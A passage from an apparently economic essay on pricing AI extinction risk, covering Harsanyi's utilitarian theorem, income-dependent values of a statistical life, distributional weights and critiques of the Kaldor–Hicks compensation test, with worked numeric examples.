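The main argument against catastrophe aversion is that it increases the expected number of deaths. Suppose a planner would rather have two people in a group of 100 die for certain than accept a 1% chance that all 100 die. Acting on this preference doubles each person's risk from 1% to 2%. Everyone in the group would object, and concern for their safety gives the planner no reason to overrule them. One of the axioms in Harsanyi's theorem is that a planner should defer to such unanimous preferences. Pratt and Zeckhauser make the related point that someone who might turn out to be either of two equally wealthy people has no reason to care whether one of them bears the whole risk or they share it equally.

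Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends a different approach, which looks at how unequal each possible outcome would be. For every outcome, it finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it equally. It then takes the average of those levels, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that survivors have a well-being of 100 and the dead have zero, and that we measure the equal level by averaging the square roots and squaring the result. With one certain death, this gives

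(0.99 × 10)² ≈ 98.

With a 1% chance that everyone dies, everyone fares the same in either outcome, so the average score is 0.99 × 100 = 99. The risk to the whole group therefore reduces the score by 1 point, while the certain death reduces it by about 2. This difference grows with the aversion to inequality. On this view, a VSL sum would overstate how bad extinction is compared with scattered deaths, because extinction leaves nobody worse off than anybody else. Fleurbaey acknowledges a tension between caring about inequality and respecting people's own preferences about risk, since the people in this example are indifferent between the two lotteries.

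### How extinction differs from other disasters

People are averse to disasters partly because of what disasters do to survivors. If a mine explosion kills 100 people in a small town, families lose several members and the town may never recover. Extinction would leave no survivors, so this reason for fearing large disasters does not apply to it.

Another difference makes the standard VSL too low for extinction risk. Workers who accept a dangerous job know that if they die, their surviving children can inherit their savings. The VSL formula includes the value of this bequest in v, the utility of a person's wealth after death. If the children die too, v falls, the loss u − v grows, and the parent should be willing to pay more for the same cut in risk. Parents would also pay to protect their children for the children's own sake, which is a separate concern. Neither concern depends on valuing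 people who are not yet born. Wage studies cannot measure these extra amounts, because no job puts a worker's whole society at risk along with the worker.

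## When does adding up payments agree with Harsanyi's utilitarian sum?

A sum of payments and a sum of utilities both use only each person's own chance of death, so neither includes an extra loss if everyone dies together. They can still differ on whether a safety programme is worth its cost, because a dollar counts the same in the first sum whoever pays it, but counts for more in the second if a poor person pays. The two sums give the same answer if people share the cost in proportion to what the lower risk is worth to them.

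### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s, many economists thought it unscientific to measure social welfare by adding up people's happiness, because they saw no sound way to measure happiness or compare it between people. Abram Bergson had suggested that each person choose a formula for social welfare that fits their own ethical judgments. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) revived the sum with an argument about choices under risk.

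Harsanyi assumed that every individual, and a planner who chooses for society, obeys the axioms of expected-utility theory. One of these axioms requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the option with the highest average. Harsanyi also assumed that the planner follows unanimous preferences. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner, and if everyone prefers one of them, so does the planner.

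It follows that the planner must maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ.

Mongin (1994) calls this relationship "affine", which allows for an added constant, but a constant doesn't affect any choice.

In the proof, the planner's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities, because the planner follows unanimous preferences. A coin flip between two options gives each individual the average of their utilities from the two options, and the same is true for the planner. So averaging every individual's utility must also average the planner's, and the same holds for any other mix of probabilities. The planner's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with or without an added constant, because no other function has this property.

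Other formulas can lead the planner to overrule everybody. Suppose a planner who favours equal outcomes scores each outcome by multiplying two people's utilities. Outcome A gives them utilities of 1 and 0, outcome B gives them 0 and 1, and outcome C gives them 0.4 each. Both people prefer a coin flip between A and B, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, to getting C for certain. But the planner scores A and B at 0 and C at 0.16, and so chooses C.

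### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Utility has no natural unit, so we can multiply all of one person's utilities by ten without changing any of their choices. If we also divide that person's weight by ten, the planner's choices stay the same. To say that two people count equally, we need a way to compare their utilities. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis or depend on value judgments depends on how much factual information we have about people. He also argued for equal weights with a separate theorem about an impartial observer who has the same chance of becoming anyone in society. Such an observer would want the highest average utility.

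Amartya Sen objected that even an equally weighted sum might not measure welfare. Someone with log utility is indifferent between $31,600 for certain and a coin flip between $10,000 and $100,000. For Harsanyi, this means going from $10,000 to $31,600 improves the person's life as much as going from $31,600 to $100,000. But the person might be indifferent because they dislike risk, even if the second step would improve their life much more than the first.

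John Weymark formalised the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first published in 1991. He and Sen argued that expected-utility theory only needs utility to rank a person's options, while utilitarianism needs it to measure how much better one option is than another. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepted that they had both ignored a feature of expected-utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out, but he was still not persuaded by the defence of Harsanyi that uses it.

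Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote Sen's verdict that Harsanyi's result is "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it is mathematics and doesn't establish utilitarianism. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this verdict without further examination, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves answers it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She denies that "well-being" names a precise quantity that we could measure separately and compare with expected utility. If she is right, Sen's question of whether the two match has no definite answer until we decide what "well-being" means.

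Sen's objection matters for pricing extinction risk because a utilitarian needs to know how much more a dollar does for a poor person than for a rich one. Under log utility, a dollar does ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income. If that estimate comes from people's choices about risk, and those choices partly reflect caution, the true factor could be higher or lower than ten. Choosing a number takes an ethical judgment as well as data, though few people doubt that a dollar does more for the poor.

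### Payments as a weighted sum of utilities

Suppose a programme lowers everyone's risk of death by Δp and charges person i an amount tᵢ. Write Vᵢ for the utility that this person would lose by dying and uᵢ′ for their marginal utility of money. If the changes are small, the programme changes their expected utility by

Δp × Vᵢ − tᵢ × uᵢ′.

Harsanyi's sum multiplies each person's change by their welfare weight aᵢ and adds up the results. If we set aᵢ = 1/uᵢ′, each person contributes

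Δp × Vᵢ/uᵢ′ − tᵢ = Δp × VSLᵢ − tᵢ,

because a person's VSL is the utility of survival divided by the marginal utility of money. Adding this up over everyone gives total payments minus total cost. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, state the general result: for small changes, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the same as a utilitarian sum whose weights are inversely proportional to the marginal utility of money.

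Adding up payments is therefore one of the sums that Harsanyi's theorem allows, at least for small changes. Critics who accept his premises can only object to the weights, which favour the rich. With log utility, the marginal utility of money is one divided by income, so each person's weight equals their income. Someone with ten times the income gets ten times the weight, or a hundred times if the curvature of utility is 2.

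The two sums no longer agree when changes are large, because Harsanyi's weights are constant, while the weights in a sum of payments change whenever a policy makes people richer or poorer. The weights in a sum of payments also rise with a person's risk of dying, because of the dead-anyway effect, but an extinction risk raises everyone's weight by the same factor.

### One programme and two people

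In a hypothetical society of two people with log utility, one has an income of $100,000 and a VSL of $10 million, and the other has an income of $10,000 and a VSL of $1 million. Each would lose 100 units of utility by dying, because VSL divided by income is 100 for both.

A programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points gives each of them 0.1 units of utility. The rich person would pay about $10,000 for it and the poor person about $1,000, a total of about $11,000.

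Suppose the programme costs $8,000 and they split the bill equally. The programme passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because the $11,000 they would be willing to pay in total is more than the $8,000 cost. But paying $4,000 lowers the rich person's utility by 0.04 units and the poor person's by 0.4. After counting the programme's benefits, the rich person gains 0.06 and the poor person loses 0.3, so the programme fails a utilitarian test with equal weights.

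Now suppose it costs $15,000 and the rich person pays for all of it. It then fails the Kaldor–Hicks test. But it passes the utilitarian test, because the rich person loses only 0.05 units overall while the poor person gains 0.1.

| Who pays | Highest cost that passes the Kaldor–Hicks test | Highest cost that passes the equal-weight utilitarian test |
|---|---|---|
| The rich person pays everything | $11,000 | $20,000 |
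| Each pays in proportion to income | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Each pays half | $11,000 | $3,600 |
| The poor person pays everything | $11,000 | $2,000 |

These figures are calculated as if each dollar a person pays lowers their utility by as much as the first. The exact log calculation makes most of the figures slightly lower but doesn't change the result of either test in the two cases above.

In the second row, the tests agree because income and willingness to pay (WTP) are proportional. If everyone pays the same fraction of what the programme is worth to them, either everyone gains or everyone loses. The weights then make no difference, because the planner is following a unanimous preference.

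With a local risk, the two sums can also disagree about whom to protect. Suppose the government can afford either a flood barrier that cuts the rich person's risk by 0.1 points or one that cuts the poor person's risk by 0.5 points. The rich person would pay $10,000 for the first barrier and the poor person $5,000 for the second, so adding up payments favors the first, although the second brings five times as much utility. Governments never face this choice with extinction, because nobody can lower the risk for the rich alone, so there the two sums disagree mainly because of how the cost is shared.

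### What this means for taxes

The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about $1,200 per American, and on their conservative inputs it would be worth about $1,960 to the average American. If VSL is proportional to income, the programme would be worth only $980 to someone with half the average income. An equal tax would charge that person about $1,200 and leave them worse off, while a tax proportional to income would charge them about $600 and leave them better off.

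The median disposable income in the United States is about 80% of the mean, according to the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*. If incomes are lognormally distributed, as economists often assume, this much inequality means an equal tax would reduce utility about 1.56 times as much as a proportional one. The programme's conservative benefit-cost ratio is only 1.6, so an equal tax would use up almost all of its margin, while a proportional tax would preserve it.

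Governments have less control over who pays for safety if it means waiting longer for AI's benefits. The sum of payments and Harsanyi's equally weighted sum would agree if the delay cost everyone the same share of their income. But if AI would have raised poor people's incomes by a larger percentage than rich people's, the delay would cost the poor a larger share of their income, and the equally weighted sum would justify less delay than the sum of payments.

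### Does a utilitarian value all lives equally?

A utilitarian who counts everyone's utility equally can still place more value on saving a rich person than a poor one. Adler and colleagues prove this under the usual assumption that money is worth more to the living than to the dead. A richer person enjoys more utility in each remaining year and so loses more by dying.

The two-person example left this out by giving both people the same loss. We can estimate the difference with the log utility function from Jones's growth model, in which a year of life is worth 6 units of utility at an annual consumption of $40,000. It is worth 6.9 to someone who consumes $100,000 and 4.6 to someone who consumes $10,000. If the two have equally long to live, the richer person's life counts 1.5 times as much in an equally weighted sum and 15 times as much in a sum of payments. Most of the advantage that payments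 give the rich therefore arises because an extra dollar is worth less to them, and only a small part because their lives are better.

Prioritarians, who think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, can remove even the factor of 1.5. Before adding up people's utilities, they apply a function to each one that rises more slowly at higher levels. Adler and colleagues find that if this function is the logarithm of each person's expected utility, and money has no value after death, saving the rich and the poor has the same value when both face the same risk. But the planner's formula is no longer a weighted sum of expected utilities, so the planner has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises, the requirement to obey the expected-utility axioms.

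### How VSLs differ between countries

Incomes vary much more across the world than within most countries. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) estimated VSLs for 189 countries, from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. They started from an American VSL of $9.6 million and assumed VSL is proportional to income.

In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) give newer estimates from a project led by the World Health Organization. They set each country's VSL at 156 times its income per head, the American ratio. They describe the estimates as interim, and the WHO has not adopted their method as its recommended one.

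| Country group | Viscusi and Masterman, 2015 dollars | Pega and colleagues, 2024 international dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $107,000 | $360,000 |
| Lower-middle income | $420,000 | $1.55 million |
| Upper-middle income | $1.2 million | $3.82 million |
| High income | $6.4 million | $10.29 million |

An international dollar buys as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States. Prices are lower in poor countries, so their figures are higher in international dollars than at the market exchange rates Viscusi and Masterman used. The newer study also starts from a higher American VSL.

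The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, a 2025 review of 277 studies from 49 countries, recommends setting the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries as a group, $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world. It also recommends assuming that VSL is proportional to income.

The figures for poor countries are mostly extrapolations. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found only 26 studies from the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. The extrapolations depend on the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Viscusi and Masterman's average VSL for low-income countries is $107,000 with an elasticity of 1. It would be $931,000 with the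 elasticity of 0.52 that they estimate for the United States, and $1,000 with an elasticity of 2.

An elasticity close to 1 is more believable for such large differences in income. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) argues that the values of 0.4 to 0.6 that US agencies typically used give nonsensical results for much poorer populations. With an elasticity of 0.5, the average person in Burundi, who had an income of $260 in 2015, would pay about $66 a year, a quarter of their income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. An American would pay 1.7% of theirs. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) uses surveys to estimate an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

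The gap between rich and poor Americans in a sum of payments may therefore be narrower than log utility suggests. With an elasticity of 0.5, an American with ten times another's income would have a VSL only about three times as high.

### A world sum that counts income

If VSL is 156 times income everywhere, the total that N people would pay to cut their risk of death by Δp is

N × Δp × 156 × average income = 156 × Δp × world income.

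The number of people cancels out, so removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth 1.56 times the world's annual income, or about 300 trillion international dollars, before any correction for the size of the risk. Americans account for about 15% of this total and 4% of the world's population.

Adding up payments would give the same value for saving a country of 100 million people with incomes of $50,000 as for saving a country of one billion people with incomes of $5,000, because the two countries have the same total income. A utilitarian who gives everyone equal weight, and who thinks each person has about the same to lose, would say that losing the second country is ten times as bad.

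This does no harm when the only question is whether people are together willing to pay enough to cover a programme's cost, because a larger population with the same total income has no more money to spend on safety. It is a problem if someone treats the sum as a measure of how bad extinction would be, and many people would find it a serious fault in a method meant to count lives.

### One value for every life

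Governments usually avoid placing a lower value on poor people's lives by using one VSL for the whole country. Adler and colleagues describe strong resistance to separate values. In one American case, officials rejected a higher VSL for airline passengers, who had above-average incomes, even though the passengers would have paid for the regulation as well as benefiting from it.

A uniform VSL is a compromise between payments and equal treatment. With a local risk, it stops the government from building the flood barrier in the rich neighbourhood simply because people there would pay more. It doesn't change the total for extinction, because everyone's risk falls by the same amount, so the average payment times the number of people equals the sum of the individual payments. In the two-person example, the average VSL is $5.5 million, so the programme is valued at $5,500 per person and $11,000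 altogether, the same as before.

The uniform value can also hide the harm to the poor person, because it treats the benefits equally even though a dollar of cost is still harder for the poor to pay. If the programme is valued at $5,500 per person, it looks well worth charging them $4,000 each, although the poor person would pay only $1,000 for it.

The OECD recommends that analysts normally use each country's own VSL. It accepts that one shared value can make sense for a group like the European Union, where each country typically has one vote, or for problems that cross borders, such as climate change. Extinction risk crosses every border, so there is a good case for using a shared value there too. But if that value is the population's average VSL, the world total again stays the same.

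Applying the American VSL to everyone would give a much larger total. At 13.4 million international dollars per life, the American figure that Pega and colleagues use, removing a 1% risk would be worth more than five years of world income, which nobody could collect. Robinson and colleagues point out that the roughly $1,000 an American would pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk is much or all of a year's income for people in some countries.

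The choice matters if the United States decides to count foreign lives. Shulman and Thornley see a case for this and cite the Biden administration's social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide emissions that includes harm to people abroad. On their conservative assumptions, the programme would save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. Before discounting, these lives are worth $35 trillion at their American VSL of $7 million, or $13.5 trillion at the OECD's world average of $2.7 million. Both figures far exceed the $1.27 trillion for Americans alone.

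### Weighting the dollars

A more thorough correction multiplies each person's gains and costs by a distributional weight that is larger for the poor. Adler and colleagues note that this approach has been influential in Britain and Europe, while American practice has mostly used unweighted sums. If the weights are proportional to the marginal utility of money, they cancel the advantage that payments give to the rich, and the total becomes Harsanyi's sum, with everyone's utility counted equally.

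In the two-person example, we can give the rich person's dollars a weight of 1 and the poor person's dollars a weight of 10. The benefits are then worth

$10,000 × 1 + $1,000 × 10 = $20,000.

If each person pays $4,000, the weighted cost is $44,000 and the programme fails. If the rich person pays $15,000, the weighted cost is $15,000 and the programme passes. Both results match the utilitarian test. The analyst has to weight costs as well as benefits, because weighting only the benefits would also approve the equal split.

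Weights strengthen the case for rich countries to pay for safety. Suppose a dollar has a weight of 1 for someone with the world's average income, about 24,000 international dollars a year. With log utility, an American's dollar then has a weight of about 0.28, so a programme that costs American taxpayers $400 billion has a weighted cost of about $112 billion. The lower weighted cost matters only to a government willing to count benefits abroad. Within one country, the weights mainly affect how to share the cost.

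The usual argument against weights is that governments can help the poor more cheaply by giving them money. In the version of the programme that costs the rich person $15,000, the poor person gains 0.1 units of utility and the rich person loses 0.05. If the rich person instead gave the poor person about $1,000, without the programme, the poor person would gain about as much and the rich person would lose only 0.01. When such gifts are possible, it is better to choose safety programmes by the sum of payments and deal with inequality separately.

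This argument works best within a country that already has taxes and benefits. No world government exists to make similar transfers between countries, and national governments often don't make them at home. Pega and colleagues therefore ask analysts to report how benefits and costs fall on richer and poorer groups. They note that practical methods for using distributional weights are only now emerging.

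### Why spend millions when charities can save a life for $5,000?

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends charities that save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. Some critics of Jones's calculation ask why anyone should value a life at $10 million when the same money could save 2,000 lives elsewhere.

The $5,000 is the cost of saving a life in one particular way, while the $10 million is based on what Americans would pay for small cuts in their own risk. A cheap way to save lives in one country doesn't reduce what people in another will pay for their own safety. The same objection would apply to most American rules on road safety or pollution. Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley claim that AI safety is the cheapest way to save a life.

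The critics have a point if everyone in the world counts. On the conservative assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $2.2 million per American life saved. Counting all 5 million lives it would save worldwide in expectation lowers this to $80,000 per life, which is still 16 times what the charities need to save one.

The gap almost disappears when we add up payments. At Viscusi and Masterman's average VSL for low-income countries, a $5,000 donation that saves a life is worth about $107,000, or 21 times its cost. At the OECD's world average VSL and the 7% discount rate, the programme is worth about 17 times its cost. The programme comes closer to the charities by this measure because the people it protects are richer on average than the people the charities help. Someone who thinks all lives count equally should therefore compare the cost per life, which is much lower for the charities.

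The charities could not spend the programme's whole $400 billion at that price, because the cheapest opportunities would run out long before the money did. To spend it all, they would have to save 8 million lives a year for ten years, which is about one in eight of all deaths in the world, including deaths from old age.

The $10 billion for AI safety is a more realistic comparison. At $5,000 a life, the charities could save 2 million people with it. AI safety work would match them if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points. That cut is about 26 times the one needed to pass Shulman and Thornley's test for Americans alone, but only 4% of the AI risk they assume for the decade. Someone who counts every living person equally, and who expects $10 billion of AI safety work to cut the risk by less than this, should give the money to the charities.

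## Does a compensation test make sense when everyone could die?

An economist who puts welfare weights on payments has to decide how much more a dollar benefits one person than another. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed their compensation test in 1939 so that economists could judge policies without making that comparison. The test can give contradictory answers even for ordinary policies, and a risk of death adds a problem because nobody can compensate the dead.

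### Judging a policy without comparing people

In 1846, Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept bread expensive. This helped consumers and hurt landlords. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* explains, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' losses only if everyone counted as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought that assumption unwarranted. Kaldor replied that economists didn't need it, because they only had to show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off. Whether the landlords should actually receive any money was, he said, "a political question".

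*The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks, 1939) took up Kaldor's idea three months later. Hicks compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that all work on different principles. An economist has to weight the readings to combine them, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, even equal ones. Harsanyi's theorem, published 16 years later, also leaves the choice of weights open.

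Hicks took compensation more seriously than many later users of the test. Past reforms had usually gone ahead without it, and he wrote that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims". He did not think losers should always be compensated, but he wanted economists to consider every reform together with a way of compensating them, such as a change in taxes, and to count any production lost as a result. Adding up willingness to pay (WTP) leaves out both the means of compensation and the lost production.

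### Changes that pass in both directions

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Allan Feldman explains this with a diagram in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, but simple numbers also show it. Suppose Adam likes a loaf of bread as much as two bottles of wine, and Eve likes a bottle as much as two loaves. Under policy X there are 10 loaves and 5 bottles. Adam has one loaf and Eve has the rest. Under policy Y there are 5 loaves and 10 bottles. Eve has one bottle and Adam has the rest.

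Under X, Adam has 1 loaf and Eve has 9 loaves and 5 bottles. Under Y, Adam has 5 loaves and 9 bottles and Eve has 1 bottle. Switching from X to Y makes Adam better off and Eve worse off, but it passes the compensation test because Adam could give Eve his 9 bottles. She would then have 10 bottles, which she prefers to what she had under X, and he would have 5 loaves instead of 1. Switching back to X also passes, because Eve could give Adam her 9 loaves. He would then have 10 loaves, which he prefers to what he had under Y, and she would have 5 bottles instead of 1.

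Scitovsky proposed that a change should pass only if its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson thought even this was too weak, because the answer could still depend on how people shared the goods at the start. He wanted to compare all the distributions each policy makes possible.

In practice, cost-benefit analysis adds up each person's compensating variation, the payment that would leave them as well off after a change as before. This is WTP for people who gain and willingness to accept (WTA) for people who lose. The analysis doesn't check whether the goods needed for compensation exist. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the sum can be positive even when the winners can't compensate the losers.

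Suppose there are always 100 loaves of bread and 100 bottles of wine. Adam spends 80% of his income on bread and the rest on wine, and Eve does the opposite. A reform raises Adam's share of total income from a quarter to three-quarters, which makes bread more expensive and wine cheaper. At the new prices, Adam would pay up to 39% of total income for the reform, and Eve would need at least 27% to make up for it. Subtracting her figure from his gives a net gain of 12%, although there is no more bread or wine than before. If Adam tried to compensate Eve, she would spend most of the money on wine and push up its price, so the money would buy her less than it would at the prices used in the calculation. Reversing the reform would also show a gain of 12%.

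Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) argue in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations* that when prices change, a positive sum is necessary for compensation to be possible but usually not sufficient, even if the government can transfer money without waste. Ruling out contradictions would require all households to have almost identical preferences of a special kind, so that everyone spends an extra dollar in much the same way, and no real economy meets this condition.

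Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, partly defends Kaldor's test. He thinks it works best as a test of economic efficiency, and that economists can avoid contradictions by asking whether compensation would be possible in an imaginary economy that can produce less than the real one. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency used the Kaldor–Hicks test to justify valuing the lives lost to climate change by unweighted WTP. The philosopher John Broome, in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, objects that the test was discredited 70 years ago and that comparisons of people's wellbeing are unavoidable.

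How much this matters for extinction risk depends on the size of the policy. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of US output, so it would hardly change most prices. An AI that raised growth to 10% a year could greatly change the prices of labour, land and computing power. So adding up what people would pay or accept at today's prices is a reasonable way to judge the programme but an unreliable way to judge the AI.

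### How the test can favour the status quo

A large risk can also produce the opposite problem, where a change and its reversal both fail the test. With a curvature of 2 and payments limited to one year, no payment would be enough for people free of a 1% extinction risk to accept it, but people already living under that risk would give up only 64% of the year's consumption to remove it.

Suppose an AI project creates this risk for Americans and would earn its owners $20 trillion, after allowing for the danger to the owners. If the project has not started, it fails the test, because no payment within the year would make the public accept the risk. If it is already running, shutting it down also fails, because the public would pay only about $12 trillion to stop it and the owners would lose $20 trillion. The test therefore supports whichever situation already exists. Scitovsky's two-way rule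 can't decide between them, because neither starting nor stopping the project passes.

The conflict is smaller if people can spread the payments over ten years. The public would then pay up to about $28 trillion to stop the project and would need about $41 trillion to accept it. A project worth $20 trillion now fails the test whether or not it has already started. A project worth $35 trillion still fails if it has not started and passes if it has.

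Settling such a case requires deciding whether the public has a right to safety or the owners have a right to continue. This is especially hard for AI, because companies already run AI systems, but most of the extinction risk would come from systems they haven't built yet. Someone who treats the risk as new would ask how much compensation people would accept to bear it, while someone who treats it as part of ordinary technical progress would ask how much they would pay to remove it.

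### No sum compensates the dead

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, raises an objection that goes deeper than these contradictions. He assumes that the winners actually compensate the losers, which makes the test harmless because nobody ends up worse off. He then considers a project that will immediately kill someone who cannot leave money to others. No finite amount could compensate that person, because money is useless to the dead. Every project that causes a death would therefore fail the test, however much good it did.

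The economist E. J. Mishan noticed this problem in 1969. He pointed out that governments usually don't know whom a project will kill, and that people accept finite payments for small risks. An analyst can therefore add up those payments instead of pricing the death itself. Analysts estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the same way.

Broome thinks this solution takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. He imagines that a computer has put the names of the people who will die in a sealed box. The project can pass the test only if the box stays shut, because those people would refuse any payment if the government opened it. In another case, the government plans to close the only treatment centre for a fatal disease, and it already has test results showing who is ill. It can compensate everyone cheaply as long as it withholds the results.

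The method can also rank a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person, because only the known person would refuse any amount of compensation. And if people ignore any chance of death below one in ten million, a country of 50 million could kill five people at random and the method would count no loss.

Broome concludes that a project's value should depend on what happens, not on what people expect when the government approves it. Hicks had noted that, strictly speaking, economists can tell only after the event whether an economy has reached an optimum. Gould and Thaler found a similar conflict in health care, where a society's preferences can change once it learns who will be sick, even if it already knew how many would be.

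Broome does not claim that life has infinite value. Money is a poor measure of death, just as roses are a poor measure of good weather. No number of roses could make up for a wet day, but that doesn't make a dry day infinitely valuable. He argues that the test can show a project is worth doing if the winners pay compensation, but cannot show that a project is wrong, because a project that kills someone might still do more good than harm.

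Harsanyi's sum can handle such projects because it compares losses of utility, which can be finite even when no payment could make up for them. An economist could also ask how much money someone would have to lose while alive to be as badly off as if they were dead. This amount, called the equivalent variation, can be finite, like the 82% of consumption for 40 years in the earlier calculation. Broome calls the idea "conceptually staggering" and sees no real possibility of using it. The measure would also need weights for the marginal utility of money, which would bring back the comparisons between people that Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid.

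### How extinction changes Broome's argument

In Broome's examples, the government knows that someone will die but not who. Extinction would kill everyone, so the only uncertainty is whether it happens. Suppose a sealed box held the names of the people who will die. With a 1% risk of extinction, it would contain either everyone's name or no names, so opening it would not reveal a few victims whose interests conflict with everyone else's.

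Broome accuses governments of ignoring something they know, that at least one person will die and could not be compensated. With a 1% extinction risk, the government doesn't know this, because there is a 99% chance that nobody will die from it. If the government is as uncertain as its citizens, it can't take advantage of their ignorance, which removes part of the unfairness.

The unfairness returns if the developer knows more than the public. Suppose a company estimates a 5% risk from its safety tests but tells the public the risk is 1%. With a curvature of 2 and payments spread over ten years, people would want about 40 times as much extra consumption to accept a 5% risk as a 1% risk. The company would resemble the government that keeps the medical results to itself, except that it would be hiding the size of the danger rather than the names of the victims.

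Broome's example of ignored risks also becomes more serious. If people ignore any risk below one in ten million, a developer could divide a dangerous project into 100,000 steps that each carry a risk just below that level. Together, the steps would create about a 1% chance of extinction, but nobody would ask for compensation for any of them. An analyst would therefore have to price the steps together.

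The test also still gives a strange result when it compares one death with many. A project that is certain to kill one named American fails however much it pays. A project with a 1% chance of killing all 330 million Americans could pass if it paid them enough over ten years, even though it would kill 3.3 million people in expectation. Linnerooth observes in *Murdering Statistical Lives* that the public seems to prefer saving known people in immediate danger to preventing future dangers to unknown people. The victims of extinction are known, but the danger is neither certain nor immediate, so a payment can still make the risk look acceptable.

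### Does consent beforehand answer Broome?

Mishan replies that people are the best judges of their own interests. If someone accepts a sum of money to bear a risk, aware that they don't know how it will turn out, economists should accept that sum as the cost. Broome answers that people cannot know their interests accurately when they do not know the future. The person who will die has an interest in refusing every offer, but doesn't know it.

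Broome's answer, taken this far, would rule out many reasonable choices. Someone who takes a risky job for higher pay has not made a mistake just because an accident later kills them. They had to decide without knowing the outcome, and the chance of a better life may have been worth the danger. Mishan is right that consent given before the outcome is known can matter, even when the outcome is extinction.

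The harder problem is that the test does not require anyone's consent. At most, it can show that people might have accepted compensation if someone had offered it. A worker can refuse a dangerous job and choose a safer one, so the pay for the dangerous job reflects the choices of people willing to do it. Nobody can opt out of an extinction risk, so even people who would refuse any payment have to face it. The Kaldor–Hicks test also doesn't require anyone to pay the people who would accept compensation.

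Requiring everyone to consent would be too strict as a general rule. Every flight creates a small risk for people on the ground, so a single person could stop all air travel. People can reasonably accept such risks without a separate payment because they benefit from a general practice that lets everyone fly. A 1% risk of extinction is too large to justify this way unless the people who bear it also share in the benefits of taking it.

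### Reducing the risk and imposing it

The compensation test is much easier to defend for a programme that reduces extinction risk, because everyone becomes safer and the only losses come from paying for the programme. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative inputs, taxing each person 62% of what the lower risk is worth to them would cover the cost and still improve everyone's prospects.

Compensation would then be actual, because taxes would be set so that nobody paid more than their benefit. This is close to Hicks's proposal that economists judge a reform together with its taxes. Broome's objection also has much less force here, because the programme itself doesn't kill anyone. If it fails and humanity dies out anyway, the programme will have cost people only money.

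Governments could not match each person's tax exactly to how much that person values safety, because they don't know that value and people who expect to be taxed on their answers have a reason to understate it. A tax proportional to income might come close. But someone who thinks the extinction risk is zero would see any tax as a loss. Everyone would expect to gain only if they broadly agreed that the danger exists and that the programme reduces it.

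Some safety measures would also impose losses beyond higher taxes. If a government delayed an AI that could cure a fatal disease, some patients would die before the cure arrived. No payment could compensate them, so Broome's objection applies to these measures as well as to the risk of extinction.

Imposing an extinction risk for the sake of growth is harder to justify, because everyone faces the danger while the profits may go to a few. Jones's calculations of acceptable risk assume that AI raises everyone's consumption together. If most of the gains go to shareholders, other people face the same danger for a smaller reward. The sum of payments could still be positive, even if very few people received the profits.

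Actually compensating people for a small enough risk would be expensive but not obviously impossible. To make up for a 1% risk at the end of a decade, each American would need about $12,300 a year for ten years, or about $4 trillion a year in total, a seventh of US output. An AI that raised growth to 10% a year would add more than this to annual output within two years. But people in other countries would also have a claim, and no ten-year payment could make up for a much larger risk.

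### When households cannot insure against AI

People may also have good reason to oppose an AI that passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if it cannot kill them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a household that might lose its income in an AI singularity, a sudden jump in productivity. The household can't buy the private shares that AI owners hold, so it can't fully protect itself by investing in AI.

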